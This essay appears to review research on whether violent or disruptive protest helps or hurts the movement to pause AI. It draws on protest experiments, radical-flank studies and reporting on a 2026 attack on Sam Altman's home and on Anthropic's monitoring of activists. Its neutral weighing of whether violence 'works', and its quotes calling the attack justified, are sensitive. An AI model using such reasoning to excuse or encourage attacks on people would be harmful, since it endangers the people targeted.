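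## Evidence on whether radical tactics help or harm a cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that attacks on AI companies make a treaty less likely, while some dissenters on LessWrong think violence could gain time for one. Campaigners disagree similarly about blockades. These disputes are about how other people would react, so argument alone can't settle them. Researchers have studied whether radical tactics helped or harmed older movements, but they measured opinions, votes or the fall of governments, none of which is very close to an international ban on a technology.

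### What people say after reading about a protest

In the most common kind of study, volunteers read a news story about a protest and then say how much they support the cause. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled such experiments in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support*, and a participant in the LessWrong debate cited their results after the attack on Sam Altman's home. Non-violent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the average person who read about a non-violent protest was more supportive than about 60 per cent of people who had not. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12.

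The interval around the figure for violence is wide enough to include a modest loss of support or a small gain, so the figure does not show that violence has no effect. Most experimenters also compared violent protest only with non-violent protest, without a control group that read about neither, so there is less evidence on whether violence is worse than doing nothing.

Orazani and colleagues count blocking roads and peacefully occupying government buildings as non-violent, because the protesters don't intend physical harm to opponents or their property. By that definition, Stop AI's blockades and PauseAI's marches are both non-violent, so the average effect doesn't show which group has the better tactics.

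Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Non-violent tactics won a movement much more support than violent ones, mainly because people thought non-violence was morally better rather than because they expected it to work. This finding supports the critics who wanted Yudkowsky to say first that terrorism is wrong.

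These experiments all record what people say shortly after reading a story. *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, excludes laboratory studies for that reason.

Sceptics also point out that surveys don't measure the effects of fear. A violent group may lose everyone's approval and still get its way if officials would rather give in than face another attack. In some American survey experiments whose participants included public officials, violent protests drew disapproval but also made a policy response more likely. However, fear would help the AI safety community only if frightened executives slowed down, and they could hire more guards instead.

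Publication bias is another worry, since few academics would want to publish a paper that seems to recommend riots. This bias probably has some effect, but such papers do exist. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, argue that repeated waves of riots can exhaust a government's resources and its will to hold out. That process requires crowds that keep coming back, so a lone attacker could not produce it.

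### The radical flank effect

Radicals may also change how people see the moderates in their movement, which is called the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates gain support because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one. It reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or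 to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

The table gives the average scores for the moderate group in the climate experiment.

| Attitude to the moderate group | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
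| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect. In the climate experiment, extreme aims did not significantly change support for the moderates. Radical tactics made the radical group itself less popular, but participants who had read about them were no less favourable to climate policy in general.

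If this carries over to AI, Stop AI's blockades make PauseAI look more reasonable, and its demand for a permanent ban makes little difference to PauseAI. But Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments may have favoured a positive result, because participants read about both groups within minutes and so found it easy to contrast them. They also expect that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by blurring the two groups together, which nobody in the experiments tried to do.

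Opponents of the AI campaigners treated them as a single group within days of the attack on Altman's home. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who wrote that the rhetoric of the "pause/stop crowd" was out of control and had always had the potential to cause violence. People who have trouble telling PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI apart may well accept that grouping.

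The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of attempted murder. Stone-throwing was the worst violence in the climate experiment, and the animal rights group only advocated violence in some cases. The flanks in this research are also organised groups within a movement, whereas Daniel Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on a public server.

Evidence from real movements is less consistent. Some correlational studies find that radicals helped moderates, and others find no effect. Cause and effect are hard to separate because radicals sometimes adopt extreme tactics when moderates are already winning the public's attention.

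### Disruptive climate protest

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues questioned about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. This fits the experiments, though people who started following climate news that month might have come to support Friends of the Earth for other reasons.

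According to a research summary from Commons Library, disruptive tactics also bring more media attention and more active support for the groups that use them. This is compatible with the finding that radical groups become less popular, because a group that loses the approval of millions can still gain a few hundred volunteers. A small group may care more about the volunteers.

Formosa Deportiva quotes Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI, calling such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He predicts an "immune response" from society and thinks AI companies would use the opportunity to call campaigners criminals. R Street Institute's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* similarly argues that property damage lets the authorities talk about the protesters' behaviour instead of their grievance.

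Research on radical flanks suggests that Fournes's own organisation could gain from tactics he deplores. His opposition might contribute to that gain, since Simpson and colleagues think the contrast between moderates and radicals could be stronger when moderates publicly distance themselves. This isn't a reason for him to change his mind, because he may be right about the movement as a whole, and he can't know beforehand whether people will notice that he has distanced himself.

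### Campaigns against governments

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared the outcomes of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the mainly violent ones.

*The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* uses the Philippines as an example. Communist guerrillas spread to every region of the country but never took power. In the mid-1980s the reformist opposition united behind Cory Aquino, who insisted on non-violence, while a citizens' organisation trained half a million people to monitor the election. President Marcos fled in February 1986.

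People sometimes quote a much larger, sixfold advantage for non-violence. That figure is for campaigns facing a government crackdown, as Orazani and colleagues note when citing it, so it has little bearing on protesters in San Francisco.

Critics object that campaigners don't choose their tactics at random. Suppose that tactics make no difference at all, that campaigns against weak governments succeed 60 per cent of the time, and that campaigns against strong ones succeed 10 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of non-violent campaigns but only 20 per cent of violent ones face a weak government, then the success rates are

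non-violent: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent;

violent: 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent.

The gap is as large as the one Chenoweth and Stephan found, and it comes entirely from the choice of opponent. They tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but nobody can measure everything that makes a government easy to topple. Their data also leave out peaceful campaigns that never grew large enough for historians to notice.

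Chenoweth and Stephan counted only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so their evidence doesn't cover an attack by one man. Research on terrorism is a closer comparison. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved about 7 per cent of their policy objectives. Most peaceful pressure groups probably fail often too, so this figure would be more informative alongside the success rate of similar peaceful groups.

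Chenoweth's explanation of why non-violent campaigns succeed may apply to AI better than their success rates do. In Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth says that a campaign wins when it disrupts the groups and institutions that support the status quo, such as security forces, business elites and state media, or gets them to stop cooperating. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is its staff. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, and Evan Hubinger agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Violence that made employees fear for their families would give them a reason to unite behind the company instead.

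The other advantage of non-violence is that more people are willing to join. This matters most to movements that could attract many supporters, because they have more to lose by alienating people. Fear of AI is now common enough that AI campaigners are in this position.

### Riots, rain and votes

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic vote share rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in counties near non-violent protests.

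Many riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but people are less likely to riot in the rain, so whether a place had a riot depended partly on luck. Wasow compared places with different rainfall and estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 per cent, probably enough to make Richard Nixon president. In The New Yorker's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020), he says that non-violent protest achieved much of what militant activists wanted without splitting the Democratic coalition.

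*Do protests work?* rates the evidence on violence as medium in quality and the evidence on non-violence as low. Wasow used rain as a natural experiment for the violent protests but had no equivalent for the peaceful ones, and counties that were already sympathetic may have held more of those. The review's author, who has donated to PauseAI US and acknowledges hoping that protests work, is about 90 per cent confident that they do in some contexts, mostly because of better studies of other peaceful protests. For example, rain on the day of the 2009 Tea Party protests reduced the Republican vote in the 2010 midterm elections by about one percentage point, presumably because fewer people had turned out to protest.

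Studies that rely on rainfall can be misleading, however. In a similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, the weather in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict the election result. Weather in those periods should not have affected the vote, so the method was probably picking up something else, and the reviewer excluded the study from the pooled results.

How far Wasow's finding applies to AI is uncertain. The riots he studied spread through whole neighbourhoods and frightened people who lived nearby, whereas few voters expect someone to firebomb their home. Concern about AI also cuts across party lines, according to campaigners, so frightened voters would have no obvious party to turn to. But even without pressure from voters, politicians who feel personally threatened could drive a backlash, especially after the shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home.

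### Opinion and recruitment after the attack

Public reaction to the attack on Altman's home was more divided than talk of a backlash suggests. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that several X users called the attack "justified". One compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, and called both men heroes. People who post about an attack are a poor sample of the public, so these comments show that some people approved but not how many.

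Opinion was already turning against AI before April. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites a Gallup survey, published in March 2026, in which the share of Generation Z excited about AI had fallen from 36 to 22 per cent and the share angry about it had risen from 22 to 31 per cent. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that by October almost three in four Americans feared that AI could threaten human survival, and more than 90 per cent thought it important to establish guardrails.

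These polls can't isolate the effect of the attack, because their questions and respondents differed and the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation happened between the polls. Still, the October figures make it unlikely that the attack had stopped the public from taking the risk of extinction seriously.

PauseAI's recruitment figures support the same conclusion. The group had been gaining roughly 50 volunteers a week until alarming news from inside the industry raised the number to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Its protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week may also have added some recruits. The attack plainly hadn't stopped people from joining, though nobody can say how many more would have joined without it.

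Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said in an article carried by Formosa Deportiva that handing out leaflets in south London had never been easier. Many people who stopped to talk were worried about children's thinking skills or sloppy work in offices, and he heard about "killing everyone" more often from young people. A movement that grows this way will include many people who don't share the founders' main fear.

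### Security and monitoring at the companies

The companies' response is easier to see. An executive at a security firm told The Straits Times that demand for protection had clearly risen in recent months. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn somebody, and the police made no arrest. San Francisco police have answered several reports of threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Executives have also begun to reconsider how they discuss their products in public.

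Anthropic's security measures go beyond guards and locked doors. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists, which he described as a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic's job advertisement and its managers' remarks support much of his account. The company offered $180,000 to $230,000 a year for an intelligence specialist to track and investigate global threats, and it listed activism among them alongside terrorism and crime.

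In a 2025 podcast interview, the Anthropic security manager Keon Ellison said that Samdesk, a company that detects risks for its clients, had given an hour's warning that a protest would start early. His team used the time to take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another speaker from Anthropic's security staff said the goal was "proactive and predictive" management of threats.

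Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. In July it had told the Wall Street Journal that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

This confirms that Anthropic watches for protests and keeps track of people it is worried about. It does not show that the company keeps files on people just because they protest, although an advertisement that lists activism beside terrorism gives campaigners a fair reason to ask whether it does. The podcast predates the attack on Altman's home, so the attack can't be why Anthropic started monitoring protests.

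Violence can still make such a system harsher. Anthropic once reported a man to police after he told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking, and Anthropic declined to give the police the messages. The law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, had some sympathy for the company, which could be liable if it stayed silent and somebody got hurt. But he expects AI companies to report more harmless people as public hatred of the companies grows.

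### The predicted backfire

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, written before the attack, lists many ways violence would hurt the cause. The table compares some of its predictions with what happened afterward.

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| A single violent act brands the whole movement as extremist | Some commentators blamed the movement, but PauseAI later recruited faster than before |
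| News coverage turns from the risks of AI to crime | Coverage in April was largely about the attack, but by autumn the risks were back in the headlines |
| Politicians avoid anyone linked to the movement | Two senators proposed protections for AI whistleblowers in June, though cancelled meetings would rarely become public |
| Companies and the state increase surveillance | Anthropic expanded its monitoring, which had begun before the attack |
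| Frightened leaders speed up development | Nobody can easily tell, because companies had commercial reasons to hurry anyway |

The prediction of lasting stigma has been the least accurate. The essay predicted that one act would probably be enough to stigmatize the movement permanently, but within six months PauseAI was growing quickly. A commenter on the essay had anticipated this, arguing that violent people would form a separate faction and that radical environmentalists had done little damage to mainstream climate groups. The prediction of increased surveillance has been more accurate, though the timing makes it hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

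The attack was also a mild test of how violence affects the cause, because it hurt nobody, the campaign groups disowned it within days, and more alarming news about AI soon replaced it. An attack that killed an engineer, or one by a well-known campaigner, could have very different effects. The essay also predicts that China would stop dealing with a movement associated with violence, and that careful young researchers would avoid the field, a loss that might take years to notice. Mauro Lubrano, who spoke to the same reporter as Miller, said anti-AI violence will quite likely become more prominent, particularly if governments ignore demands for accountability and democratic control of AI.
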